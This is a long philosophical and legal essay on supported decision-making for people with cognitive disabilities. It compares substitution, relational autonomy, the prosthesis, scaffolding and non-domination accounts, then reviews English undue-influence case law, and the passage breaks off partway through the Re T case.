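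An interpreter might infer from Steve's love of food that he would refuse the tube. Barclay replies that she also loves food and hates needles, but would almost certainly reconsider if her life were at stake. Steve has never shown whether eating matters more to him than staying alive, and he may have no view. Whoever chooses for him is making the decision, even if she sincerely calls it an interpretation. This would be substitution by Barclay's test, but it might not meet the Committee's definition, because it could happen without a court removing his legal capacity or anyone appealing to his best interests.

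The choice of standard still makes a practical difference. Under best interests, a brother who objected to the decision would have to argue about what was good for Steve. Under best interpretation, he could produce evidence of what Steve had sought or avoided, and the decision-maker would have to answer it. This is a good reason to prefer best interpretation when such evidence exists. When there is none, calling the result Steve's decision makes it harder to see that someone else is responsible for it.

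### Whether support can be disrespectful

Advocates of Article 12 usually consider substitution insulting because it treats an adult as a child. Barclay accepts that most people with cognitive disabilities could make most of their own decisions with good support from early in life. But she thinks that when a disability is severe or profound, insisting on support can be more disrespectful than substitution.

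One of Barclay's cases is Rose, a fifty-year-old woman she knew. Rose had painful, swollen legs and was terrified of doctors. After much encouragement she saw one, who eventually diagnosed lymphoma, a blood cancer. Rose refused all further treatment. People close to her explained the illness, the treatment and what would happen without it, but she told Barclay that her legs hurt because people shot at them whenever she left the house. Her carers concluded that she had received extensive support and that they had to respect her decision. Rose died of the untreated cancer.

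Barclay accepts that a substitute might also have refused chemotherapy for Rose, because months of treatment would have terrified her, and does not argue that doctors should have forced it on her. But the substitute would have had to weigh the value of Rose's life and admit that the choice was tragic. Treating Rose's will as an order left her wellbeing out of the decision when she was deeply confused about what was at stake. Because disabled people have long suffered medical neglect, Barclay thinks such deference can express the view that Rose's life mattered less, even if the carers did not intend it, since actions have public meanings. For example, men who complimented female colleagues on their looks were demeaning them before most people recognised it.

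A defender of support can answer that Rose's carers did not have to stop caring about her survival. Groll allows Bob's doctor to keep trying to persuade him, and Rose's friends could have done the same with her until the end. Barclay's comparison also makes substitution look better than it might, because the substitute she imagines decides to leave Rose alone. A real substitute would have had the power to order treatment, and Rose would have had to live with that threat.

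Another problem with calling the outcome Rose's decision is that she clearly refused to see doctors, but much less clearly decided to leave a fatal cancer untreated. Barclay doubts that she fully understood that she would die without treatment, or what dying means. Her carers had good evidence that she didn't want to see doctors, and treated it as a decision to let the cancer go untreated. Supporters can guard against this mistake by stating exactly what the person has accepted or refused.

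Barclay's other argument concerns people who cannot speak and seem to process little language. Some philosophers propose that a trustee could reason on such a person's behalf, as a kind of mental prosthesis. Barclay compares the trustee to Ken, an imaginary man who speaks for his partner at work, at the doctor's and among friends, confidently announcing what she values. Ken is offensive partly because he assumes he can see everything in her mind. A trustee who claims to know whether Steve would accept the tube makes the same assumption about him, and so fails to acknowledge that he has a rich inner life. A substitute who admits she cannot tell what Steve wants shows him more respect.

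This is a good objection to overconfidence, but it doesn't apply to much of what supporters do. Barclay herself thinks that attentive people can often learn what someone who doesn't use words likes to eat, whom they enjoy living with and which support workers they trust, and that others should usually treat these wishes as decisive. A supporter can also present an interpretation as a guess, but the more she admits to guessing, the weaker her grounds for saying that the person made the decision.

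### Whether help can create agency

Wasserman and McMahan make a more basic objection about people with the most radical cognitive limitations, who lack self-consciousness and cannot do even simple practical reasoning. They argue that such a person cannot decide anything through a representative, because the representative's act counts as the person's own only if she guides or endorses it. They do not dispute that assistance increases the autonomy of many or most people with cognitive limitations.

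They offer two analogies. Moving someone's arm in a way she enjoys does not help her to move it unless she contributes to the movement, directs it or authorises it. A tailor who fits a suit perfectly is still the one who made it, even if the wearer shows where it pinches. A representative can likewise fit a plan closely to someone's likes and dislikes without making her its author.

Wasserman and McMahan respond mainly to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who proposes that guardians vote and serve on juries for citizens who cannot. They reply that a guardian can vote in a person's interests but cannot exercise her right to vote. Other citizens are free to vote foolishly, for instance, but a guardian who did so on her behalf would fail in his duty to her.

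The main answer comes from Bach and Kerzner, who argue that we recognise anyone's agency through how we describe what they do, and that people who know someone well may see a purpose where a psychologist sees meaningless behaviour. They cite research showing that people with profound and multiple disabilities have unexpected abilities to make decisions when others present choices in a meaningful way. If they are right, some of the people Wasserman and McMahan would exclude may be agents whom nobody has yet understood.

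The answer is a reason not to exclude people hastily, but it does not show that describing someone as an agent can make them one. Bach and Kerzner say that the other person must "reasonably" ascribe a will, which implies that an ascription can be wrong. If it could not be wrong, nobody could challenge an interpreter. A man who pulls his arm away from a needle has shown that he does not want the injection, but he has not, by doing so, decided against the operation it was meant to prepare him for.

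In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Wasserman and McMahan concede that people's potential is often unknown and easy to underestimate, so it may be right to presume nearly everyone can take part in human social life, though they expect the presumption to fail for some. They also make an exception for people who once had fuller abilities, because a representative can carry out the will of someone who left instructions or merely said how she wanted to live. Dementia therefore raises different problems from a lifelong profound disability.

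### When ability declines

*Supported Decision Making with People at the Margins of Autonomy* (Peterson, Karlawish and Largent, 2022) argues that supported decision-making suits people whose abilities change, as in Alzheimer's disease. In its model, the person and the supporters identify the areas of life where the person wants help, decide what kind of help to give, and make an explicit agreement, which need not be a legal document. The paper compares the agreement to a promise, which tells everyone what to expect and makes ignoring the terms a breach of trust.

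They illustrate the process with John and his wife Jane, who has moderate symptoms of dementia. Jane's doctor offers her aducanumab, then a new Alzheimer's drug, which might improve her daily life but is expensive, requires monthly infusions and can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain. John takes notes. The couple talk it over for a week at breakfast and on evening walks, John calls the doctor twice with questions, and their daughter joins in. At the next appointment the doctor asks Jane what she wants. She glances nervously at John, who nods and mouths, "It's OK." She says that she and her family have decided together to decline.

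On the usual account of informed consent, Jane has made her own decision after taking advice. Peterson and colleagues think this account may be enough for the law but misses how the decision came about, over many days and among several people. They are right about the process, but a decision can grow out of a family's conversations and still be Jane's to overturn. To apply Groll's distinction, we can ask what would have happened if she had told the doctor yes. Her will was decisive if John would have booked the infusions, but probably not if he would have taken her home to talk it over until she changed her mind. Her nervous glance is consistent with either possibility, so the doctor would have done well to speak to her alone.

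Supporters often rely on a "life vision", a broad set of goals that guides everyday choices. For adults with intellectual disabilities, relatives may construct most of it, which raises doubts about whose vision it is. A person who develops dementia at seventy-five has had decades to form her own. Peterson and colleagues describe her supporter as the "steward" of that vision.

But they acknowledge that dementia can divide a person into what carers call a "then self" and a "now self". A lifelong vegetarian, for example, may now reach happily for her neighbour's ham. Her old principles count against letting her have it and her present pleasure counts in favour, and both are evidence of her will and preferences. A steward would lean towards her old principles, while the Committee's insistence on respecting people's decisions at all times seems to support her present choice.

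The need for help also grows. According to the review *Decision-Making Support for People With Alzheimer's Disease*, people in the early stage prefer to decide together with their carers, carers have to become more involved in the middle stage, and in the late stage they should act as surrogates. The stages are a rough guide at best. Peterson and colleagues cite interviews with people in an Alzheimer's drug trial, each accompanied by a "study partner", a friend or relative. With their partners involved, those judged unable to consent took part in decisions about the research as much as those who could consent.

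Veit, Earp and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Tradeoffs between Autonomy and Wellbeing in Supported Decision Making*, conclude that autonomy comes in degrees and that its weight against wellbeing should vary from case to case. They warn against assuming that the two conflict, since people can benefit from making their own mistakes. They would also ask how much a person values deciding for herself, because she may still value her autonomy even when it has diminished and using it makes her life harder.

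Degrees of autonomy fit awkwardly with Groll's distinction, however. Jane's abilities fade gradually, but under the distinction her word either has the force of an order or does not. One solution is to take each decision separately, so that she might keep the final say over her meals and visitors long after losing it over the sale of the house. Somebody would then have to judge whether she could make each decision, which brings back the functional test that the Committee rejects. Without such a judgment, John might gradually go from taking notes and nodding to making the choices himself, without either of them noticing. Their agreement would protect Jane better if it set dates for reviewing who was actually deciding and required someone other than John to take part in the review.

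## Why relying on others need not reduce autonomy

Jane talked with her husband and daughter for a week before deciding about the Alzheimer's drug. Philosophers who defend supported decision-making reject the view that autonomy means deciding alone, which would imply that each conversation made the decision a little less hers. But they disagree about what should replace that view, and so about what a supporter may do.

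### The argument step by step

Their common argument has five steps:

1. Almost everyone relies on other people for much of the information and reasoning behind their decisions, and for some of the values.
2. Most of these decisions are still people's own.
3. So relying on others does not by itself stop a decision from being one's own.
4. Disabled people who rely on supporters are doing what everyone does, only more of it.
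5. So relying on supporters does not by itself stop a disabled person's decision from being their own.

There is good evidence that everyone relies on others for facts and reasoning. *Scaffolding informed consent* (Wilkinson and Levy, 2024) describes couples in which one partner remembers the birthdays and the other the bills. It also cites experiments by Frank Keil and colleagues, in which people thought they understood how everyday mechanisms work until someone asked them to explain. Keil suggests that people count what others know as part of their own knowledge, though most readers of these experiments conclude that people are overconfident. McCarthy and Howard write in *Supported Decision-Making* that patients more often act on the recommendation of doctors, relatives or even strangers on internet forums than decide on their own.

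It is less certain that people can rely on others for their values without losing autonomy. Wilkinson and Levy argue that someone can be committed to equality with only a vague idea of what it requires, and fill in the details by watching people she trusts. That is plausible for values like equality or freedom, whose meaning even specialists dispute, but less so for the preferences supporters deal with every day, such as wanting a quiet flat or hating needles.

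A sceptic could accept the evidence and conclude that most people are less autonomous than they think. This would undermine the claim that people's decisions are still their own, but it would do little to justify guardianship. Judges, doctors and guardians rely on others too, so if reliance were a reason to take decisions away from people, it would apply to them as well.

The argument is weakest where it compares disabled people with everyone else. Someone buying a house may consult websites, relatives and a lawyer, compare what they say, and change lawyers if the first one seems careless. This takes what Wilkinson and Levy call "epistemic vigilance", a mostly unconscious sensitivity to signs that an adviser is incompetent, ill-disposed or talking nonsense. A woman who cannot read, and whose only regular visitor explains her bank statements to her, may be just as vigilant, but she has nothing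 to compare his explanations with and nobody to replace him. The argument therefore shows that reliance does no harm by itself, but not what else must be true for it to be harmless. Relational autonomy, the mental prosthesis, scaffolded autonomy and non-domination are four attempts to specify those conditions.

### Relational autonomy

Feminist philosophers did much to develop relational autonomy, a family of theories that make social relationships part of the explanation of how people come to govern their own lives. They opposed an ideal of self-sufficiency that one critic nicknamed the Marlboro Man, after the solitary cowboy in the cigarette advertisements. Some relational theorists claim only that people need others to become autonomous, since even a solitary adult was once a child whom somebody fed and taught. Others hold that relationships are part of autonomy itself, because even a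 person living alone understands himself through concepts he shares with other people.

The theories also disagree about whether a person can be autonomous regardless of what she values. *Towards a shared and supported decision-making model* (Pujol, Foley and Hogan, 2025) discusses a published case of a 63-year-old woman who has terminal bone cancer and has had a leg amputated below the knee. She has put her family's needs before her own all her life. She asks her doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment so that she will not burden her daughter, a single mother of two, but at other times she wants to live longer and see more of her family. She would like the doctors to speak to her daughter and let her daughter decide, but her daughter wants every possible treatment.

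On a procedural account of autonomy, such as John Christman's, a woman who lives a life of self-sacrifice can be autonomous, because the content of her values does not matter. She is autonomous if she can reflect on her values, does not feel alienated from them, and makes a choice that fits the person she has been over time. On a substantive account, she may not be autonomous. Marina Oshana argues that reflection is not enough when someone has made self-effacement a core value. Catriona Mackenzie requires less than Oshana, but the woman must still see herself as entitled to decide, which takes self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem.

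Mackenzie's condition helps explain how overprotection can do harm. An adult with an intellectual disability who has heard since childhood that she cannot manage may stop thinking that her opinion counts. But it would be perverse to use the condition as a threshold, because the people whom others had discouraged most would fail it and lose the decision because of how they had been treated. Pujol and colleagues come to a similar view about dying patients. They think staff cannot be expected to build up a patient's self-regard before she decides anything, but that checking whether her choice fits her life story is not enough. They would leave her the final say and let her confidence grow while she and the people around her work towards a decision. Supporters can likewise encourage self-trust while they help someone decide.

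These theories explain why a good relationship can make someone more autonomous, but they are less useful for recognising such a relationship. As Pujol and colleagues note, pressure from relatives or a rigid hospital policy can also narrow the options a patient gets to consider.

### The supporter as a mental prosthesis

The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis published the prosthesis idea that Barclay criticises in 2009. An artificial leg does some of the work of a missing one, but the wearer is still the one who walks. They propose that a supporter, whom they call a trustee, can similarly do part or all of someone's thinking without substituting her own ideas for his. They want to include even people whose behaviour leaves it uncertain whether they use concepts at all.

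Silvers and Francis limit what a trustee may do by comparing her to a sprinter's equipment. They defend the ban on wheeled devices in sprints because prosthetic racing feet simulate running, while wheels replace it with another way of reaching the finish. They argue that a trustee should likewise simulate the thinking the person would have done alone, not compensate with some other kind of thinking. She should therefore keep her personality out of the result, and they consider her unfit for the role if her identity is invested in it.

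Unlike an artificial leg, a supporter has preferences of her own. A mother who helps her son choose between two group homes knows which one would worry her less. Telling her to keep her own views out of the decision does not remove this preference, and may only discourage her from mentioning it, so that nobody else can allow for it. McCarthy and Howard quote Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie uses very little speech. Chew writes that the difficulty of decoding people like him "invites us to displace autistic voices with our own". She wants to avoid this, but Charlie may be unable to tell her when she has misread him, whereas the wearer of an artificial leg notices at once when it goes the wrong way. The analogy with a prosthesis is therefore most convincing for people who can correct their supporters, but they are also the people who need such support least.

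Silvers and Francis also say the trustee should be "especially energetic in presenting and exploring alternatives" and should help the person give up hopes that turn out to be unrealistic. McCarthy and Howard agree, but point out that this work takes imagination and judgment, which are hard to combine with transparency.

Their other objection is that the prosthesis model keeps the ideal of the isolated chooser. It measures a disabled person's decision by how closely it resembles one made alone, although hardly anyone else decides that way. Silvers and Francis themselves say that everyone develops their idea of a good life through dealings with others. The sprint is a poor analogy because a race must be fair to the other runners, but nobody loses if a patient gets better help with her decision. The comparison also directs the trustee's attention to what the person lacks, when she could build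 on what he can do. And people often choose a supporter for her personality. A man may trust his sister because she is blunt and has known him for thirty years, and he may not want her to be neutral.

McCarthy and Howard suggest an octopus as a better model. Its arms explore with some discretion while the brain keeps overall authority. This allows for a supporter's initiative, but it has the same flaw as the leg comparison. An arm shares the octopus's fate, whereas a supporter's interests can conflict with those of the person they support, for example if a nephew stands to inherit the house.

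The prosthesis model is valuable because it tries to give disabled people the same authority other adults have to ignore all advice and decide for themselves. McCarthy and Howard concede that their own account does not do this. They reply that the ideal of complete independence may be wrong for everyone, and that we should reconsider it for other patients too. But as long as other patients keep that authority, disabled patients would have less of it, which is hard to reconcile with Article 12's requirement of equality. It would be simpler to let each person decide whether their supporter should offer opinions. McCarthy and Howard already accept that some people will want a detached supporter and others a friend with strong views.

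### Scaffolded autonomy

The philosophers Wilkinson and Levy distinguish two ways of depending on others. Someone who asks friends about a car and then weighs their answers makes a socially supported decision. The friends supply information, but the buyer does the thinking. In scaffolded decision-making, other people do part of the thinking. The model is the navigation of a large ship, where the crew divide the work by a fixed procedure and no one member could put all the information together alone.

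Wilkinson and Levy believe that people often need others to help them apply their own values. A woman may know without any help that she values self-determination, yet need other people's help to work out what it requires when it conflicts with something else she cares about. A hospital that keeps those people away to protect her independence may then prevent her from acting on her own values. Wilkinson and Levy conclude that respect for autonomy includes a duty to provide support.

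In practice, a doctor talking to a woman with breast cancer would ask whom she had turned to before other big decisions. The doctor would tell her that many people need to talk such decisions over and give her time to do so, but would not insist. Wilkinson and Levy extend this even to abortion, assisted dying and organ donation, where clinicians usually try to shield patients from other people's influence. They rightly reject a common test under which influence counts as interference if the patient would have decided differently without it. Daniel might never have taken the room if his friend had not gone with him to see it, but that does not make the friend's company an intrusion.

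The claim that other people are literally part of someone's thinking needs more evidence than Wilkinson and Levy give. Keil's experiments concern mechanisms such as zips and flush toilets, and the results also fit the view that people overestimate what they know. A woman who feels that she shares her accountant's knowledge may still be unable to tell when he is cheating her. But the practical advice does not depend on the claim about shared thinking. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025), which considers language models as scaffolds for medical consent, accepts that such help is useful whether it is part of autonomy or merely assists it.

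Taken too far, the theory could help a manipulator. If other people partly make up a woman's values, a nephew who has talked her into giving him the house can say that his influence is now part of her values. Wilkinson and Levy answer that "outsourcing does not go all the way down". In their view, her basic commitments are hers alone, and whatever she takes from others has to develop naturally out of her values as a whole. She must also be relying on people who share those values and respect her enough to listen. Wilkinson and Levy admit that doctors rarely know a patient well enough to apply these limits, and they call for research into how to tell a helpful relative from a harmful one.

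The limits are harder to apply to adults whose parents or care services have chosen most of the people they spend time with. Other adults have hardly any company. *Disability, Aging, and the Importance of Recognizing Social Supports*, a Bioethics Today editorial on the model of Peterson, Karlawish and Largent, objects that the model assumes a network of trusted friends and relatives, when people with dementia tend to be isolated. If Wilkinson and Levy are right, isolation deprives them of both practical help and the conversations in which they would have worked out what they want.

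### Non-domination

McCarthy and Howard take their alternative from republican political philosophy. According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. O'Shea's *Disability and Domination* adopts a definition from Pettit's earlier work, on which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. This is domination even if he never interferes, and the other person may still live in uncertainty and learn to flatter him.

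O'Shea applies this to people who depend on care. He uses "micro-domination" to mean power over decisions that are each too small to take to court but together shape a life. Darby Penney, who was a psychiatric patient on and off, wrote that she felt most intruded upon in everyday matters such as when to eat or use the telephone and whom to spend time with.

Two objections to the republican view matter for supporters. Marilyn Friedman points out that anyone able to help a woman up the stairs is also able to throw her down them, so if such power is always domination, care is too. O'Shea replies that the aim is to control this power rather than abolish it, and that freedom from domination is one good among several. The second objection comes from Matthew Kramer, who imagines a gentle giant who could tyrannise a village but dislikes meddling so much that he lives alone in a cave. It seems odd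 to call the villagers unfree. By the same reasoning, Daniel's sister might ask why she should put up with checks on a power she would never abuse. O'Shea answers that a person who needs help often cannot be sure his supporter would never abuse it, and that without checks he would need her permission to do what other adults do by right. That seems correct, but checks also take up good supporters' time, and McCarthy and Howard acknowledge that this burden could push supporters into hasty judgments about what the person wants.

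In the usual republican theory, power stops being arbitrary when some control forces whoever holds it to respect people's interests, which may differ from what those people think their interests are. O'Shea accepts that the theory therefore leaves room for paternalism. McCarthy and Howard's stricter version ties the supporter's power to the person's "evaluative perspective", meaning the stable attachments, dislikes, interests and goals through which someone sees the world. People can have such a perspective without ever having reflected on it.

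They contrast this with *Doe v. District of Columbia*, a 2007 ruling by a US federal appeals court about surgery on people with intellectual disabilities. The patients had expressed clear wishes, but the court held that, because they had never been legally competent, the decision should depend on "a good faith belief as to the best interests of the patient" and did not have to take those wishes into account.

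McCarthy and Howard's goal is a decision that the person endorses. They set five conditions, the first three for endorsement itself and the others to keep it possible over time:

1. The supporter can publicly justify the decision in terms of the person's evaluative perspective.
2. The person has had an opportunity to contest both the decision and the supporter's role.
3. Nobody can interpret the person as contesting.
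4. The person has periodic opportunities to affirm that this is the right supporter.
5. The person can refuse a supporter without giving reasons.

A composite case in Pujol and colleagues' article, based on several real patients, shows what these conditions involve. Mrs Mia is seventy-five, has advanced cancer and is sometimes confused. Staff who know her say she speaks her mind. Her confusion eases in hospital, but she is still weak, nauseous and in pain, so a worried doctor telephones her son abroad. He moves into her room. Morphine relieves her pain but makes her drowsy and more confused. Her son tells the weekend doctor that she tolerates it badly and does not want to be in that state. As a compromise, the doctor stops the continuous dose and allows only single doses. Her mind clears, but the pain returns. She never disagrees with her son in front of the staff. He lets only one nurse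 be alone with her. When that nurse gives her a dose, the two sometimes exchange a conspiratorial smile and agree not to tell him.

The son does offer a justification in his mother's own terms. But she had agreed to the morphine, so someone needed to ask her how much pain she would accept for a clearer head. She has few chances to contest his view because he hardly ever leaves the room. He came because a doctor rang him, which doesn't mean she chose him as her spokesman. To meet the condition of periodic reaffirmation, staff would have to ask her more than once, without him there, whether she wanted him in that role. She might want him at her bedside but not in charge of her pain relief. If she could refuse him without giving reasons, she would not have to explain this to a son who is already grieving.

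### Whether silence is enough

Most of the staff saw no sign that Mrs Mia was contesting anything, but the nurse had seen one, or something close to it, in her smile. The smile might have meant only that she wanted to spare her son's feelings, but it was a reason to ask her. Whether a person appears to be contesting something depends on who is watching and who else is in the room.

O'Shea gives further reasons to distrust silence. People stop protesting when protest has never worked, or when they have come to believe that they are inferior. He quotes a US National Council on Disability report, which found that psychiatric patients whose wishes the system has ignored for years often "become resigned to their fate". The problem is more basic for someone like Charlie, because a supporter who misreads him will miss his objections. McCarthy and Howard say that their account applies mainly to people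 whose activity gives clear signs of an evaluative perspective, though they warn against recognising only signs that are familiar to most people.

McCarthy and Howard require more than silence. Supporters have to draw out possible objections, and doctors, advocates and social workers should form their own view of what the person wants and challenge a supporter whose account differs. McCarthy and Howard also use these safeguards to answer the charge that they have reinvented substituted judgment. Their supporter has to ask the actual patient and explain the decision openly, whereas a substitute may imagine what the patient would want if fully informed and need not defend the result to anyone.

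If a supporter and an outsider cannot resolve a disagreement about what the person wants, McCarthy and Howard think the outsider should defer to the supporter unless there are good reasons not to. This is often sensible, because it favours whoever knows the person best, but it weakens the protection by also favouring the supporter, whose power the conditions exist to limit. There is little reason to defer when the supporter stands to gain or the decision is irreversible.

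A person's silence is better evidence of agreement if they have said no before and seen it make a difference. This is one reason the small choices in O'Shea's account matter. If a woman's refusals of supper or a bath have never changed anything, her doctors can infer very little from her failure to object to an operation.

When Barclay says that a supported person's will must be structurally decisive, she requires the person to give an order. The absence of objection is weaker than that, even at its best. In McCarthy and Howard's account, the supporter helps to shape the decision and the person endorses it. This sets too low a standard for people who can give orders. It is more useful for people who show what they care about but seldom give what others would recognise as an instruction.

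### Whether support must aim at independence

If reliance is harmless under the right conditions, it is not obvious that supporters should try to reduce it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that one aim of support is to build people's confidence and skills so that they can exercise their legal capacity with less support in future "if they so wish". States must also provide training that helps people decide when they need less support or none. Building skills is therefore a general aim, but each person decides whether to use those skills to manage with less help.

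It seems right that support can be permanent. People do not expect someone with an artificial leg to eventually manage without it. Wilkinson and Levy compare some supports to training wheels on a bicycle and others to a permanent buttress on a building. Withdrawing help for someone's own good can be paternalistic. Barclay recounts Seana Shiffrin's example of a man who refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because he thinks the friend asks for help too often and should learn carpentry. He has not interfered with anything, but he has put his own judgment about his friend's good in place of his friend's. If a service cut a woman's support hours to make her more independent, it would save money, but it would also be putting its judgment about her good in place of hers.

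Supporters can just as easily make the opposite mistake and do too much for a person. O'Shea describes "learned helplessness", in which people lose abilities because others act for them instead of helping them to act. A man who has never been to the bank alone may say that he does not wish to, and his supporters can quote the Committee to justify continuing as before. His wish would mean more if he had tried going alone a few times. On the non-domination account, even people who want as much help as possible need some skills, because someone who cannot question or refuse a supporter has lost the main protection against her. Someone who reasonably depends on others for shopping, paperwork and most of the thinking may still need practice in telling them to stop.

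### What each account forbids

Daniel's sister told him that she would rather he stayed with their parents. The accounts disagree about whether she should have.

| Account | What a supporter must not do | Whether the sister may state her preference |
|---|---|---|
| Relational autonomy, procedural | Steer someone into a choice he would feel alienated from on reflection | Yes, if he can reflect on it and stand by what he chooses |
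| Relational autonomy, substantive | Undermine his sense that he is entitled to decide | Yes, unless it makes him doubt that the choice is his to make |
| Mental prosthesis | Let her own views or personality into his thinking | No |
| Scaffolded autonomy | Cut him off from people he thinks with, or press values on him that are not his | Yes, and it may help him if she shares his values and listens |
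| Non-domination | Hold power over his decisions that she could use without regard to what he cares about | Yes, if he can contest what she says and dismiss her |

The prosthesis account is too strict here. Daniel knows his sister well and would probably guess her opinion if she kept it to herself.

Now suppose that his sister is wise, shares his values and never presses him, but he cannot replace her. She could satisfy the other accounts, but on the non-domination account her position would still wrong him. That account is easier for an outsider to apply, though it may seem harsh on a good sister. An outsider can find out whether he is able to dismiss her, when someone last asked him about her, and whether she was in the room. The other accounts depend on whether she has kept her preferences out of his thinking, which nobody can observe, and whether her influence has helped him work out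 what he values, which takes long acquaintance to judge.

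## When a supporter's influence becomes undue

If Daniel can dismiss his sister, that is a good sign about their relationship, but it does not settle whether a landlord should honour a lease he signed after talking to her. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a decision when somebody else's influence on it went too far. If courts apply the doctrine too narrowly, supporters can take people's homes and savings with the owners' signed consent, but applying it too widely gives banks and landlords a reason to refuse signatures from people who use supporters.

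The legal scholar Jillian Craigie compares six models of undue influence in *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*. She draws on the UN Committee, disability organisations and English law, and adds her own proposal. The models differ on whether the supporter must have done something wrong, whether the decision must harm the person, and how much well-meant persuasion is acceptable.

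Craigie points out that in English medical law, a doctor's support can fall short of good practice without counting as undue influence. Guidance on consent tells professionals not to put any pressure on a patient, but courts uphold consent that patients gave under considerable pressure.

### Threats, fear and deception

The first model comes from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which uses signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation both to warn of undue influence and to define it. Craigie calls this the modes of influence model because it depends only on how the supporter and the person interact.

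One of her examples comes from a good practice guide by the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland. A group of tattoo enthusiasts befriends a young woman with a mild learning disability and urges her to get a tattoo. A tattoo artist connected to the group then persuades her to have several large ones, and the cost would leave her struggling to pay her bills. The group may also have told her that she can stay only if she goes ahead. The guide recommends checking that she knows her options and the advantages and drawbacks of the tattoos, and giving her a suitable place and enough time to think.

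This would help if she had misunderstood the price, but it would do little about the threat. She could know everything about the tattoos and still have them done because she is afraid of losing her friends.

The Committee's definition is easy to teach, and an outsider can look for the signs without judging anyone's mental capacity. It also leaves most supported decisions in force. Its main weakness is that a supporter can dominate someone's decisions without showing any of the signs. Examples are the kindly nephew who talked his aunt into giving him her house, and a mother who has made every choice for her son since he was born and whom he has never thought of contradicting.

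### The overborne will

English courts look mainly at what the influence did to the person who made the decision. The classic statement comes from *Hall v Hall*, an 1868 dispute over a husband's will. According to the Pall Mall Gazette's *Undue Influence*, nobody doubted his sanity, and the only issue was whether his wife had unduly influenced him. The judge, Sir James Wilde, told the jury that relatives may appeal to affection, gratitude or pity, but may not use pressure that overpowers "the volition without convincing the judgment". He included pressure to which someone yields "for the sake of peace and quiet", and said that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". The jury rejected the will.

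The leading modern authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (Bingham, Nicholls and colleagues, 2001), a ruling by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. The judges held that influence is undue when a person's consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of" their free will. They thought a more precise test was impossible because people gain and use influence in too many ways.

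A court applying this test has to consider how much pressure the particular person could withstand. In a 2007 case, the judge observed that merely talking to someone weak and ill may tire them into agreeing to anything. According to Maitland Chambers' summary, *In the matter of the estate of Winifred Victoria Edwards (2007)*, Edwards was frightened of T, a man who drank and was verbally abusive. He told her lies about J and J's wife, and she came to allege that they had put her in a nursing home to die, when in fact they had wanted her to come home with them. The court found that she was simply doing as T told her when she changed her will.

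The test can detect forms of pressure that nobody has thought to list, but Craigie has two worries about applying it to supporters. One is that a judge who must consider the person's mental state may treat a disability as proof that the person gave in. The other is that the test allows a great deal of pressure, provided the person ends up convinced. In *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885), the judge said that undue influence over a will means coercion, and that persuading someone by considerations "which you may condemn" is legitimate. In *Baudains v Richardson* (1906), another court put it more strongly: "Influence may be degrading and pernicious and yet not undue influence".

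A more recent case in the Court of Protection concerned a 22-year-old man with physical and intellectual disabilities. His mother strongly opposed a stay in residential rehabilitation, and so did he. She said of the two of them, "we are one opinion". The court recognised that her influence on him was pervasive, but accepted that the objection was his own.

### Inferring influence from the situation

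Most influence takes place in private, so direct proof is often impossible to get. In property and contract cases, English law therefore lets a court infer undue influence from the circumstances. According to Bingham and colleagues, the person who wants to cancel a transaction normally has to prove two things:

1. They placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over them.
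2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the relationship between the two does not readily account for it.

Courts always presume influence in certain relationships, including those between parent and child, guardian and ward, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. Marriage is not one of them, because it is not strange for a wife to give her husband a large benefit out of affection. Because of the second requirement, that the transaction call for an explanation, courts don't treat every Christmas present from a child to a parent as suspect. The classic example of a transaction that meets this requirement is a gift too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. The worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the better the explanation has to be.

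Once the claimant has proved both points, the other party has to produce evidence that they did not abuse their position. Bingham and colleagues cite a nineteenth-century case in which an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to mortgage their future inheritance to pay his debts. There was no direct evidence that he had pressured them, but he did not appear in court to explain himself, and the children won.

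The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person had independent advice. But a person can understand that she is giving away her house and still be unable to refuse. The court must therefore decide whether the advice had what the judges called an "emancipating effect". Winifred Edwards, for instance, told her solicitor that T looked after her fully, although J's wife did her washing and shopping.

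The appeals in *Etridge* show that legal advice can be a weak safeguard. Wives had offered their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. The banks usually asked a solicitor to confirm that he had explained the documents, a system the wives' lawyers called a charade. The judges nevertheless refused to make banks or solicitors find out whether a husband had pressured his wife, because the questioning would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. They required only reasonable steps to make sure she understood the practical consequences. The courts are still working out these rules, and *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) includes a Supreme Court decision of June 2025 in its review of the law.

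Craigie argues that a supporter and the person they support would meet the first requirement almost by definition, since support involves trust and dependence. The presumption would then work well in the case of the kindly nephew. He would have to explain why his aunt gave him her house, and neither she nor anyone acting for her would have to prove that he lied or made threats. She would also keep her power to make other decisions.

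It is hard to say which supported decisions should call for an explanation. If every decision that could seriously harm the person does, people with supporters will need independent advice before taking risks that other people take freely. The presumption also does nothing about a supporter who bullies someone into a sensible decision, because sensible decisions seldom need explaining. It would be less intrusive to apply the presumption only when the supporter, or someone close to them, stands to gain. That would cover the house but not Daniel's lease, and the law would still need another test for supporters who bully with good intentions.

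### When a mother's faith became her daughter's refusal

Medical cases seldom involve financial gain, so they show more clearly whether undue influence requires wrongdoing. *Re T* (Donaldson, Butler-Sloss and Staughton, 1992) concerned a young woman whose mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness and whose father rejected that faith. Miss T had told her father a month or two earlier that she was not a Witness. She was in a road accident when 34 weeks pregnant, and a few days later she was in hospital with pneumonia, in severe pain and taking pethidine, a narcotic.

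After some time alone with her mother, Miss T told a nurse "out of the blue" that she did not want a blood transfusion, which nobody had suggested. She was alone with her mother again in the ambulance to the maternity unit, and soon afterwards repeated the refusal. A doctor told her that transfusions were not often necessary after a Caesarean, and she signed a refusal form that nobody had read to her or explained. Her baby was stillborn, and she became critically ill and lost consciousness. Her father and boyfriend went to court.

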